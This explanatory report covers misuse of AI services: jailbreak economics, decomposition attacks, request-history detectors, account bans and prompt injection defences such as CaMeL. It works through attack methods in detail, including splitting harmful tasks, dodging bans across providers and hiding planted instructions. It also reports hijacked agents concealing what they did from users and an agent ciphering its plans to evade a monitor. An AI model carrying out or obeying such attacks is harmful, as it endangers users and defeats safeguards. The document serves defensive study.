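That test probably does not measure what a determined attacker could achieve. The researchers had to force the agent to keep using a cipher, because a monitor could otherwise read its plans, and it still wrote between a quarter and three quarters of its messages in plain text. A better-designed attack might hide more of the messages with less loss of capability. All of the tests also used harmless questions, on the assumption that the results carry over to harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues recommend that companies not count on capability loss when arguing that a model is safe to release, unless they have measured it for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

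Capability loss can hinder a novice more than an expert. An expert can spot a wrong step in a protocol and ask again, while a novice may follow it and waste weeks of laboratory work. Even a small drop in accuracy could therefore matter a great deal to someone who cannot tell which answers are wrong.

### Finding a method and reusing it

The main weakness of all these cost measures is that they price the discovery of a jailbreak, while many attackers only need to use one. If finding a method costs F, sending a disguised question costs c, and people use the method n times, then

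cost per use = F/n + c

If a group uses a method 1,000 times and it cost $14,000 to find, each question costs $14 plus the price of the messages. Someone who copies the method from a forum pays only for the messages. A high work factor protects a service from each attacker separately only if attackers do not share what they find.

An attack developed for one model can also work on others. The LessWrong forum post *from safety research prompt to cross model universal* describes turning a prompt written for safety research into a universal jailbreak for one model in two to three hours. Confirming that it worked on three of four leading models took about three days. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with the institute's 10-minute result with a public attack. According to FAR.AI's announcement, some of the building blocks in its successful jailbreaks took about fifteen minutes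 to find online.

Reusing a jailbreak becomes more expensive when the company fixes the weakness behind it, and n in the formula is then the number of uses before the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. An attacker who keeps a method secret may be able to use it for longer but bears the whole cost of finding it. Sharing or selling the method spreads that cost over more people but gives the company more chances to notice it.

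## Harm spread over many innocent-looking requests

Some attackers do not need a jailbreak, because they never send a request that a safeguard should block. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, sends them separately and combines the answers. For example, someone who wants a remote job under a false identity can ask for a CV, a cover letter and practice answers for an interview. Fraudsters have used language models in this way, and honest job seekers ask for the same things every day.

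Even a safeguard that reads whole conversations may detect nothing harmful, because the harmful task exists only in the attacker's plan and in the combined answer, neither of which is available to the service.

### A weak model and a strong one

Splitting a task well takes knowledge that a novice may lack, so researchers usually study a version with two models. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, assume that the attacker has a weak model W that answers anything and access to a strong model S that has safeguards. W can be an open-weight model, since a modest amount of extra training removes its refusals. S is a commercial service. The attack on a task X has three steps:

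1. The attacker has W split X into n smaller questions, X₁ to Xₙ, that look harmless.
2. The attacker sends each question to S and collects the answers, Y₁ to Yₙ.
3. The attacker gives these answers to W, which uses them to work out the final answer, Y.

The strong model supplies the knowledge that the weak model lacks, and the weak model does the parts that the strong model would refuse. The questions need no cipher or cover story, so the strong model doesn't have to decode anything while it works. However, on questions that the strong model was willing to answer, Brown and colleagues got worse results by splitting them than by asking them directly.

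### Misuse uplift

An attacker who already has W gains only what S adds. Brown and colleagues call this gain misuse uplift. For a set of harmful tasks T, it is

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the share of tasks that the attacker completes with the help of S, and r_weak is the share that W completes alone. If an attack completes 75% of the tasks and W alone completes 70%, the uplift is only 5 percentage points, although a success rate of 75% looks alarming.

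Easy benchmarks leave little room to measure uplift, because uplift can't exceed 1 − r_weak. If W solves 80% of the tasks, even a perfect attack on S adds at most 20 percentage points. Brown and colleagues found this problem in the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, where most of the models they tested scored above 80% with a simple template jailbreak.

Other benchmarks can't measure the uplift from splitting a harmful question into innocent-looking requests, because models don't refuse the original questions. WMDP is a public multiple-choice test of knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of its questions without refusing, so an attacker would have no reason to split them. To measure uplift, researchers need questions that the weak model (W) gets wrong and the safeguarded model (S) refuses,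 but that a strong model without safeguards could answer.

Uplift also depends on the choice of W. Brown and colleagues assume that open-weight models trail commercial ones by at least six months, and they note the gap is closing. As it closes, r_weak rises and the uplift from S falls, although the attacker is no less dangerous. They argue the measure would still be useful if the gap disappeared, because a weak model can stand in, imperfectly, for a person without expertise, and because a service can help even an attacker who has the same weights. If the attacker's own computer produces one token per second and the service produces 100, the service lets the attacker do 100 times as much work in an hour.

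### Fifty biology questions

Brown and colleagues produced suitable questions in four stages:

1. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more dangerous.
2. They kept the questions on which DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all chose the same answer, and treated that answer as correct.
3. They kept those that Claude Sonnet models refused.
4. They kept those that weak models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x22B, got wrong in at least four of five runs.

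Of 4,800 candidate questions, 4,042 passed the agreement test, and 1,227 of those also passed the refusal test. The researchers ended up with 50 biology questions. (An appendix describes three rounds with 7,500 candidates in total.) No expert checked the answers, so some could be wrong even though three models agreed on them. But across ten models, scores on the new questions had a 0.94 correlation with general ability in biology, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions. That would be unlikely if many of the answers were wrong.

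The researchers then attacked seven models with four published jailbreaks and two versions of decomposition. Each attack could call the strong model up to 12 times per question. W was Qwen2.5 7B, which scored close to chance on its own. The table shows the percentage of questions each attack got right.

| Target model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Decomposition, earlier version | Decomposition, improved version |
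|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

Decomposition had its largest advantage on GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. On Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which answered most of the questions anyway, a jailbreak worked better. With only 50 questions, differences of a few points mean little. The Claude models also scored low when asked directly partly because the researchers chose questions that Claude refused. They did not use GPT-5 to choose questions, so its score of 1.3% is better evidence.

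The improved version splits each question into more parts and uses a W trained to split them well. Brown and colleagues trained W on 700 examples that o3-mini wrote by splitting harmless exam questions, so an attacker could get the same kind of training data from a commercial model without asking for anything it would refuse.

GPT-5's scores should be compared with chance, because the questions are multiple-choice. If they have four options, as WMDP's do, guessing gets about 25% right. A model can score 1.3% because a refusal counts as wrong. The best jailbreak scored 18.7%, which is also below chance, so by the definition above the jailbreaks gave no uplift on GPT-5.

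This is a little unfair to the jailbreaks. In a decomposition attack, W always picks an option at the end, even if S refused every part. A jailbreaker who guessed whenever GPT-5 refused would score up to

0.187 + 0.813 × 0.25 ≈ 39%

if every miss was a refusal. Decomposition's 50.6% also includes lucky guesses. If W knew the answer to a share s of the questions and guessed the rest, then s + 0.25(1 − s) = 0.506, which makes s about 34%. Decomposition still comes out ahead, but GPT-5's help probably settled about a third of the questions rather than half. Real projects don't come with four options either, and recognising the right answer is easier than producing it.

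GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the sub-questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%, so the sub-questions often did not pass as harmless. The attack worked better on models that answered more of them. A more skilful attacker could probably phrase them better than a 7-billion-parameter model can.

Brown and colleagues made 15 cybersecurity questions in the same way. Uplift was smaller on these, partly because the models refused fewer of them to begin with.

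### Detectors with and without memory

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a detector could distinguish sub-questions of their refused questions from sub-questions of ordinary WMDP questions, which they counted as safe because models answer them. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

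Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on decomposition prompts. After it was trained on a fifth of the prompts from each attack, its score rose to 0.89 for jailbreaks and 0.76 for decomposition. This training favours the defender, since a real service would not have samples of a new attack.

A stateful defence judges a user's requests over time instead of one at a time. The simplest kind reads as many of the user's most recent requests as the classifier can take in, which here was fewer than 100. It worked well when about half of the requests were harmful, but an attacker can defeat it by sending so many harmless requests that the harmful ones are no longer among those the classifier reads.

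Brown and colleagues' alternative scores every request and keeps the 30 most suspicious ones, however old they are. A classifier reads these together and decides whether to block the user. With this stored history, the trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, while the larger Llama 3 70B improved from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model had been worse at classifying single prompts, so its gain presumably came from being better at connecting them.

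Harmless filler still weakened every detector. If 1% of an attacker's 400 requests are harmful, at most four of the 30 remembered requests can be harmful, and the rest are the oddest of the harmless ones. An innocent user with 400 requests also has 30 that look odd compared with the others.

An AUC of 0.86 is also not enough to ban people automatically. If the scores of attackers and innocent users follow two bell curves of the same width, a threshold that flags 5% of innocent users would catch about 45% of attackers. On a service with a million users, 100 of them attackers, it would flag about 45 attackers and 50,000 innocent people. Such a detector is more useful for choosing which accounts to examine closely.

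The test may be too hard because every simulated innocent user asked about hazardous subjects, and most real users would be easier to recognize as innocent. It may also be too easy, because the researchers assembled the histories from randomly drawn prompts, while a real biologist's requests are related in ways that could look like a plan.

### Requests that an honest user might send

A whole request can also look ordinary. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) filtered requests to each of 11 models with a second copy of the same model. The second copy rated the motive behind each request from 0 (definitely harmful) to 4 (definitely harmless), and the service blocked any request rated below 2. The researchers then tried eight published jailbreaks on 100 harmful requests.

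The filter easily caught disguises that looked strange. Hiding the request in computer code succeeded 61% of the time without the filter, but the filter let through only 2% of these prompts. It let through 75% of requests phrased as questions about the past, reducing that method's success rate only from 57% to 43%. The filter's explanations show why, as when one model rated such a request definitely harmless because it seemed academic.

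Xu, Ying and colleagues also built an attack in which another model expands a short harmful request into a detailed one. It succeeded more than 95% of the time in several settings. Their judge counted any information that someone could plausibly misuse as a success, so the figure does not measure whether the answers would have helped an attacker. They acknowledge that they did not isolate the effect of the extra detail. A filter given information about the method blocked more of the requests, but they did not measure how many honest requests it would also block.

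That penalty is hard to set because people disagree about which requests a model should answer. Xu, Ying and colleagues surveyed people about everyday requests that could serve good or bad purposes. Opinions varied, and many respondents wanted helpful answers to some of the requests despite the risk.

If an attacker and an honest user send exactly the same words, a filter that reads only those words has to treat them alike. The service can do better only by using other information, such as who is asking and what else they have asked. The value of a history follows from Bayes' rule:

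odds that the user is an attacker = starting odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Here Lᵢ is how many times more likely an attacker is than an honest user to send request i. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and that an attacker is twice as likely as an honest user to send each request. After one request, the probability that the user is an attacker is 0.02%. After ten it is about 9%, and after 14 it is about 62%, even though no single request is strong evidence.

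Multiplying the evidence from separate requests is valid only if each request is independent evidence. A vaccine researcher who asks one question about viruses will probably ask many more, so the tenth question adds much less evidence than the first. A service that treated the questions as independent would calculate a higher and higher probability that an ordinary virologist was an attacker.

### Judging the account

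To use a history of requests, a service first has to decide which requests belong to the same person. The obvious way is to group them by account, and the service can also connect accounts that share a payment card, a device or a pattern of use. It then scores the combined history and chooses a response. It might give the user a more cautious model or ask for proof of identity if the case is doubtful, and it can close the account if the case is clear. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that users who circumvent the company's safeguards can lose access.

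The service also has to act in time. Brown and colleagues count a detection as a success only if it comes before the attacker finishes the task, which leaves little time when each question takes 12 requests.

A service can also check users' identities before granting sensitive access. Such trusted-access programmes became more common in 2026. In April, OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a biology and chemistry model limited to trusted users, according to *5 ways AI models are getting too risky*. Checking identity lets a service give a vaccine laboratory and an anonymous stranger different answers to the same question, which no filter on the text can do.

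Vetting shows who a user is and perhaps why they need the model, but it can't rule out a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen password. It therefore makes sense to keep monitoring users after approving them, as OpenAI does for higher-risk security work, according to *OpenAI Restricts Access and Increases Monitoring for High-Risk Cybersecurity AI Use*.

### How many accounts an attack uses

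A simple calculation shows when bans hinder an attacker. Suppose that:

- the attack needs Q queries;
- the service flags a share f of them, each independently of the others;
- it closes an account after k flags;
- it cannot connect one of the attacker's accounts to another.

An account then lasts for k/f queries on average, so the attack uses up about

Q ÷ (k/f) = Qf/k accounts

The table starts from invented but plausible values and changes one at a time.

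| Case | Q | f | k | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10,000 | 10% | 5 | 200 |
| Shorter search | 1,000 | 10% | 5 | 20 |
| Requests that look more innocent | 10,000 | 1% | 5 | 20 |
| Cruder requests | 10,000 | 50% | 5 | 1,000 |
| Ban after the first flag | 10,000 | 10% | 1 | 1,000 |
| More tolerant service | 10,000 | 10% | 20 | 50 |

The cost of using many accounts depends on the price of each one. At $5 each, 200 accounts cost $1,000. At $150 each, they would cost $30,000, the entire budget that Clymer and colleagues allow their novice. A service that makes accounts harder to get can therefore deter an attacker without detecting any more of the attacker's requests.

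Bans work best against automated searches. An attack like the Security Institute's, which makes hundreds of thousands of queries and triggers many flags, could use up thousands of accounts. Decomposition needs far fewer queries, and they look more innocent. At Brown and colleagues' limit of 12 queries per question, a project with 100 hard questions takes 1,200 queries. If the service flags 1% of them and bans an account after five flags, the attacker uses 2.4 accounts. An attacker with one question would probably finish without being flagged.

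The service could lower k, the number of flags at which it closes an account, but that would harm innocent users. Suppose that it wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, so a programmer who sends 10,000 requests a year gets five false flags on average. If flags never expire and occur independently, a limit of five gives the programmer about a 56% chance of losing the account within the year. A limit of ten reduces this to about 3%, but it also halves the number of accounts that an attacker needs.

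A service can reduce this trade-off by counting flags per thousand requests instead of in total. Heavy users are then no worse off than light ones, but an attacker can dilute the flags with harmless requests, as in the tests of stateful detectors. As the attacker's requests become more innocent, the rate f at which they are flagged approaches the false-alarm rate of honest users, until no limit can separate the attacker from them.

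### Many accounts and many companies

The calculation assumed that the service could not connect the attacker's accounts. If it can, closing one may lead it to close the others, even those with no flags. Brown and colleagues, whose defence assumes one stable identity per user, point out that switching accounts costs money and can itself look suspicious. They suggest that providers make disposable identities harder to obtain, for example by verifying payments more strictly.

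A 2026 case shows that a service can link thousands of accounts to one campaign. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models, probably to help train a competing model. OpenAI identified more than 15,000 accounts involved, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). The earliest activity it found dates from the first week of July, almost three months before the announcement.

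Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI connected part of the activity to the Chinese company Moonshot AI but offered no hard evidence. A service can close accounts once it decides they are working together, which is easier than proving who runs them.

These operators wanted to copy a model rather than get dangerous help, but the scale matters for any threat model. They had 75 times as many accounts as the 200 in the example above. But thousands of accounts that behave alike leave a pattern that a novice's three accounts would not, so linking may work better against large campaigns than against small ones.

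Stolen accounts are harder to deal with than new ones because they come with a history of innocent requests and perhaps a verified identity, so the attacker starts with a good reputation. Banning a stolen account also locks out the person it was stolen from.

Resellers create the opposite problem by putting many people behind one account. A service that scores the account mixes those people's histories, and banning it cuts off all the reseller's customers. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required companies to get its approval before giving others direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). The rule does not apply to apps that only use a model in their own features.

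An attacker can also split the work between companies. The 1,200-query project above collects about 12 flags. On one service with a limit of five flags per account, that closes two accounts. Spread evenly over three services with the same limit, the project collects about four flags on each, and an attacker with average luck loses no accounts. Each company also sees only a third of the questions, so even a perfect review of a user's history might not reveal the project. The companies could share information about suspicious users, but then a person wrongly banned by one company might lose access to all of them.

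### Keeping a history without reading it

A stateful defence needs a record of past interactions, but many customers pay for a service that keeps none. Under zero data retention, OpenAI does not keep eligible business customers' requests or the answers to them after processing. Its older safeguards for these customers assess each interaction separately, and decomposition exploits this. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that harmful intentions often become clear only across several interactions.

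Anthropic began requiring business customers who want to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It has since announced a softer rule, under which customers who need zero retention will keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers.

A patient attacker can wait for logs to expire. Suppose a service deletes flags along with its logs after 30 days, has a limit of five flags per account, and flags 1% of the attacker's queries. The attacker can then send about 400 queries a month and stay at four flags on average, so the 1,200-query project would take three months on a single account. The service can prevent this by keeping flags for longer than the text of the queries, which reveals less about users than keeping the text for longer too.

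OpenAI's proposed solution, Private Safety Processing, works similarly. An automated system looks for patterns across related interactions, while the text stays on the customer's own servers or in storage that only the customer can decrypt. OpenAI receives a signal giving the category and severity of the suspected misuse, but its staff can't read the text, even after an alert.

This protects privacy but makes mistakes harder to correct. OpenAI may have to use a category and a severity level to decide whether to restrict a customer. A customer who wants to appeal can share the text, but doing so means giving up some of the privacy the system was meant to protect.

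Outsiders may also find it hard to check whether the system works. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says that the design is feasible but verifying it is difficult, and that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. One possible remedy is remote attestation, which lets one computer prove to another which software it is running. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, an OpenAI employee, lists it among techniques that could improve safety and privacy together.

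Attestation matters most when the customer is the attacker, because a company set up to misuse the model would want to delete the history, whereas a bank trying to catch a dishonest employee has good reason to keep it intact. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers to investigate or prevent severe risks, and may then keep their content and have people review it. But it promises to notify them in writing beforehand, which gives a malicious customer time to move to another provider.

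## Instructions planted in text that the model reads

In a prompt injection, the attacker writes something that the victim's AI agent will later read, such as a web page, an email or a file. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls this agent hijacking. The attacker doesn't send requests to the agent, so the defender can't ban them or check their request history.

### An attacker outside the conversation

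An attacker who plants instructions in text needs very little access. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (2026), Vissers and Van hamme of the security company Blue41 describe a test of a banking app's AI assistant. They sent a customer €0.02 and put instructions in the transfer's description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could deliver a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app. The attack required no access to the customer's phone.

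The attacker usually knows less than a jailbreaker does. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who does not know what the user will ask or which defence the agent has, and who finds out only about the attempts that succeed. Someone who tries to redirect payments, for example, can count the payments that arrive but not the attempts that failed. Because the attacker can't tailor the planted text to each user's request, the same text has to work for many different requests.

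An attacker can make up for much of this by rehearsing. They can subscribe to the same email assistant, send test messages to their own inbox and watch what the assistant does. The provider might notice an inbox full of failed injections, but no victim will complain. If the agent is open source, the attacker can run a private copy, and no company sees the rehearsals.

The attacker may get only one try per victim, but can try many victims. If an injection works on each of n victims with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

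1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who needs one particular person's data will almost certainly fail. An attacker who emails 1,000 people has a 99.3% chance of at least one success, and gets five on average. The 99.3% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, but they aren't if the victims all use the same product, because a text that works on one of them will probably work on many others. The attacker can also rehearse to find such a text before sending it to anyone.

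### One email, step by step

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, consider an assistant that can search a user's email and calendar and send messages in the user's name. An attack on it could go as follows:

1. The attacker sends the user a newsletter. One passage tells the assistant to find recent messages about an unannounced project and forward them to an outside address.
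2. The next morning, the user asks for a summary of unread mail. The assistant fetches the messages and adds their text to the input that already contains the user's request.
3. The model treats the planted passage as part of its task. It calls the search tool and then the sending tool. The assistant has the user's permissions, so the mail server accepts both calls.
4. The project messages leave from the user's own account. The assistant gives the user an ordinary summary that doesn't mention them.

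The attack succeeds because nothing in the model's input enforces a boundary between the user's instructions and the text of the emails. The mail server can't correct the mistake, because it only checks whether the assistant is allowed to send mail, not whether the user requested the message.

An injection can also do harm without sending anything out. In one scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), instructions in a marketing email cause the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline and has no reason to suspect the assistant.

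### Text for the model and not for the person

Jailbreakers disguise text to get it past a safeguard. Attackers who plant text in an email or web page often need to hide it from the person who receives the email or visits the page, so they exploit the difference between what a screen displays and what software extracts from the same file.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources, and confirmed 15,387 planted instructions. About 70% were in places that a browser does not display, such as comments in the page's code and the technical headers that accompany the page. Many of the others were on the visible page but too small or faint to read.

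Criminals have hidden text for AI agents in ordinary fraud emails. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails from October 2026 that carried fake invoices for about $88,000. The visible text pressed a company's financial controller to pay, while a hidden passage addressed any AI agent that handled the inbox. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails that also addressed both a human reader and an AI agent. These emails are evidence that criminals now write for agents, but they don't establish whether any agent obeyed.

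A service can remove hidden text before the model reads it, or at least preserve the signs that it was hidden. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed planted instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time when the page kept its structure. Neither defense addresses instructions in plain view. The customer could see the transfer description at Bunq, and an instruction at the end of a newsletter is visible too, though few people read that far.

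### Why detection is a weak basis

A filter for planted instructions has to distinguish them from ordinary ones, which are common in emails. "Please send me the figures by Friday" could come from a colleague or an attacker, and the right response depends on who sent it and what the user wants.

Planted instructions are harder to defend against when users give an agent vague tasks. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user specifies and found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever a message or file said. An agent with such a task is supposed to follow instructions in the text it reads, so a filter that removed them all would make the task impossible.

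Filters also do worse once the attacker adapts, even when the attacker gets only the limited feedback that Ma and colleagues allow. PIGuard, one of the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke, stopped every static attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but the adaptive attack succeeded 28% of the time. Prompt-based and trained defences have also failed against adaptive attacks.

An attack can succeed if the defenses miss a single planted instruction. Unlike the novice, who needs many good answers, the newsletter's author needs the model to forward only one message, which nobody can recall once it is sent.

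Some injections plant false data, so they contain no instruction to detect. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. In their email example, the body of the attacker's message imitates the formatting that separates one email from the next, so the model reads part of it as a second email from a trusted sender. The agent then does what the user asked, but with the attacker's data. Planted data succeeded up to 50% of the time against leading agent defences, compared with at most 0.7% for planted instructions.

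The same method worked on commercial coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. An attacker could post a comment that seemed to come from a project's maintainer and get the agent to run malicious commands. Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the agent formats its data, but attackers can usually find this out. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

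### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

The alternative is to accept that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and to build the agent so that this does little damage. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose the general principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

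| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text | Change the content of those actions |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
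| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text; another reads the text but has no tools | Corrupt what the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system turns the user's prompt into a query, then deletes the prompt before it writes the answer | Influence the query, if the user pasted the text into the prompt |

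Planning in advance would stop the newsletter attack. A plan for summarising unread mail includes reading and summarising but not sending, so the planted passage couldn't make the assistant send anything. Planning would not fully protect a user who asks the assistant to answer an email with the information the sender wants, because that plan has to include both searching and sending. A hidden passage can't add a step, but it could make the assistant search for something more sensitive and put it in the reply.

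These designs make an agent less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so developers should build agents for narrower tasks. They expect an email assistant to lose little, because its choice of actions rarely needs to depend on what a stranger wrote. A database assistant loses more if it can no longer use its first results to decide what to query next.

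Ordinary software restrictions also help but are often too coarse. A sandbox, which confines a program to certain files and connections, can stop an agent from contacting unknown servers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is the best-known attempt to turn these ideas into a complete system. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It combines a strict separation of two models with labels on data, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how the parts fit together:

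1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as a date in an email, a quarantined model with no tools extracts it. The interpreter stores the result as a variable that the privileged model never sees.
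4. Every value carries labels that record where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

The plan guarantees control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted text can affect which of the program's existing branches the agent takes but can't add new ones. The interpreter enforces this without relying on the model to recognise an attack, so an attacker gains little by knowing the design or rephrasing the text.

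The labels cover the case that planning alone does not. A policy can use them to block the assistant's reply if it contains text from a confidential message and the recipient is not one of that message's permitted readers. This works only if somebody has written a suitable policy, and a strict one will also block some replies that the user wanted to send.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured how many tasks agents still complete under CaMeL. They used 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four specialists, and gave each agent its own CaMeL protection. The share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. Unlike an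 ordinary agent, it could not try something else when it found a result that its program didn't cover.

The researchers then split the tools in AgentDojo's simulated tasks among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. The table shows attack success rates. In the last column, the agents use an extended version of CaMeL that also protects the messages between them.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Extended CaMeL |
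|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All the attacks that still succeeded when each agent used CaMeL exploited the same gap. One agent read a poisoned web page and copied its content into a message to a second agent. The second agent treated the message as its user's instructions, so its privileged model read the planted text and wrote it into the plan. The extended version closes the gap by sending instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The extension lowered performance on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

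The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than the design, because the attacks were static. GPT-5.5 had a rate of 0% even with no protection, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as general robustness. Other tests, however, suggest that restricting actions holds up better than filtering text. Ma and colleagues adapted their attack to five defences that had stopped nearly all static attacks on GPT-4o mini. Only Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use, still stopped the adapted attack.

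CaMeL doesn't stop planted text from falsifying a summary that the user may act on, or from steering the agent between branches already in the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without data policies, so their results don't show how well the labels prevent leaks. They cite work showing that the interpreter can lose track of a label when a value depends indirectly on untrusted data. A more basic problem is that if a user tells the agent to do whatever an email asks, the agent can't plan the task without reading the email.

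### Asking the user first

Many agents ask for confirmation before they send, delete or buy something. In the newsletter example, the user would see a request to forward project messages to a stranger and would probably refuse.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Reviewing a draft is easy on a desktop but much harder through a voice assistant. Skipping this review for messages to colleagues is risky, because an attacker could use such a message to ask a colleague to approve a security-sensitive action. Even a careful user can miss data hidden in a reply as invisible characters.

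The confirmation screen should also show the real action, with the full recipient and content, taken from the tool call rather than the model's description. Dziemian and colleagues note that a hijacked model may invent a plausible explanation for what it did.

### How often agents are hijacked

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues reported the results of a public competition in hijacking agents. Across 41 scenarios, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's answer to the user also concealed it. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

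Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. The participants' knowledge seems to justify this view, but their skill justifies it less, since the rates average over beginners and experts.

Developers publish their own figures, but they use different tests, so a customer can't use the figures to tell which company's agent is safer. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded 31% of the time before safeguards engaged, a figure from the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8. This overstates the risk to users of the finished product, which has safeguards. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on an internal set of tasks with connected apps.

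### Attackers in the wild

In February 2026, a vulnerability of this kind had real consequences for Cline, an AI coding assistant that used Claude to sort bug reports posted on its GitHub page. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, anyone could start this process by posting a report, and the agent had permission to run commands and edit files. Security researcher Adnan Khan found that instructions in a report's title could get the agent to run an attacker's code. The attacker could then reach the credentials Cline used to publish new versions.

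On 17 February, somebody used one of those credentials to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, which installed a separate AI agent called OpenClaw on users' computers. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it. Cline said that OpenClaw was not malicious and that it had found no evidence of exposed user data, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. The unauthorised release is certain, but SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker stole the credential. Prompt injection is the reported cause and a plausible one. Sorting bug reports does not require running commands, so limiting the agent to choosing a label would have prevented an attack of this kind.

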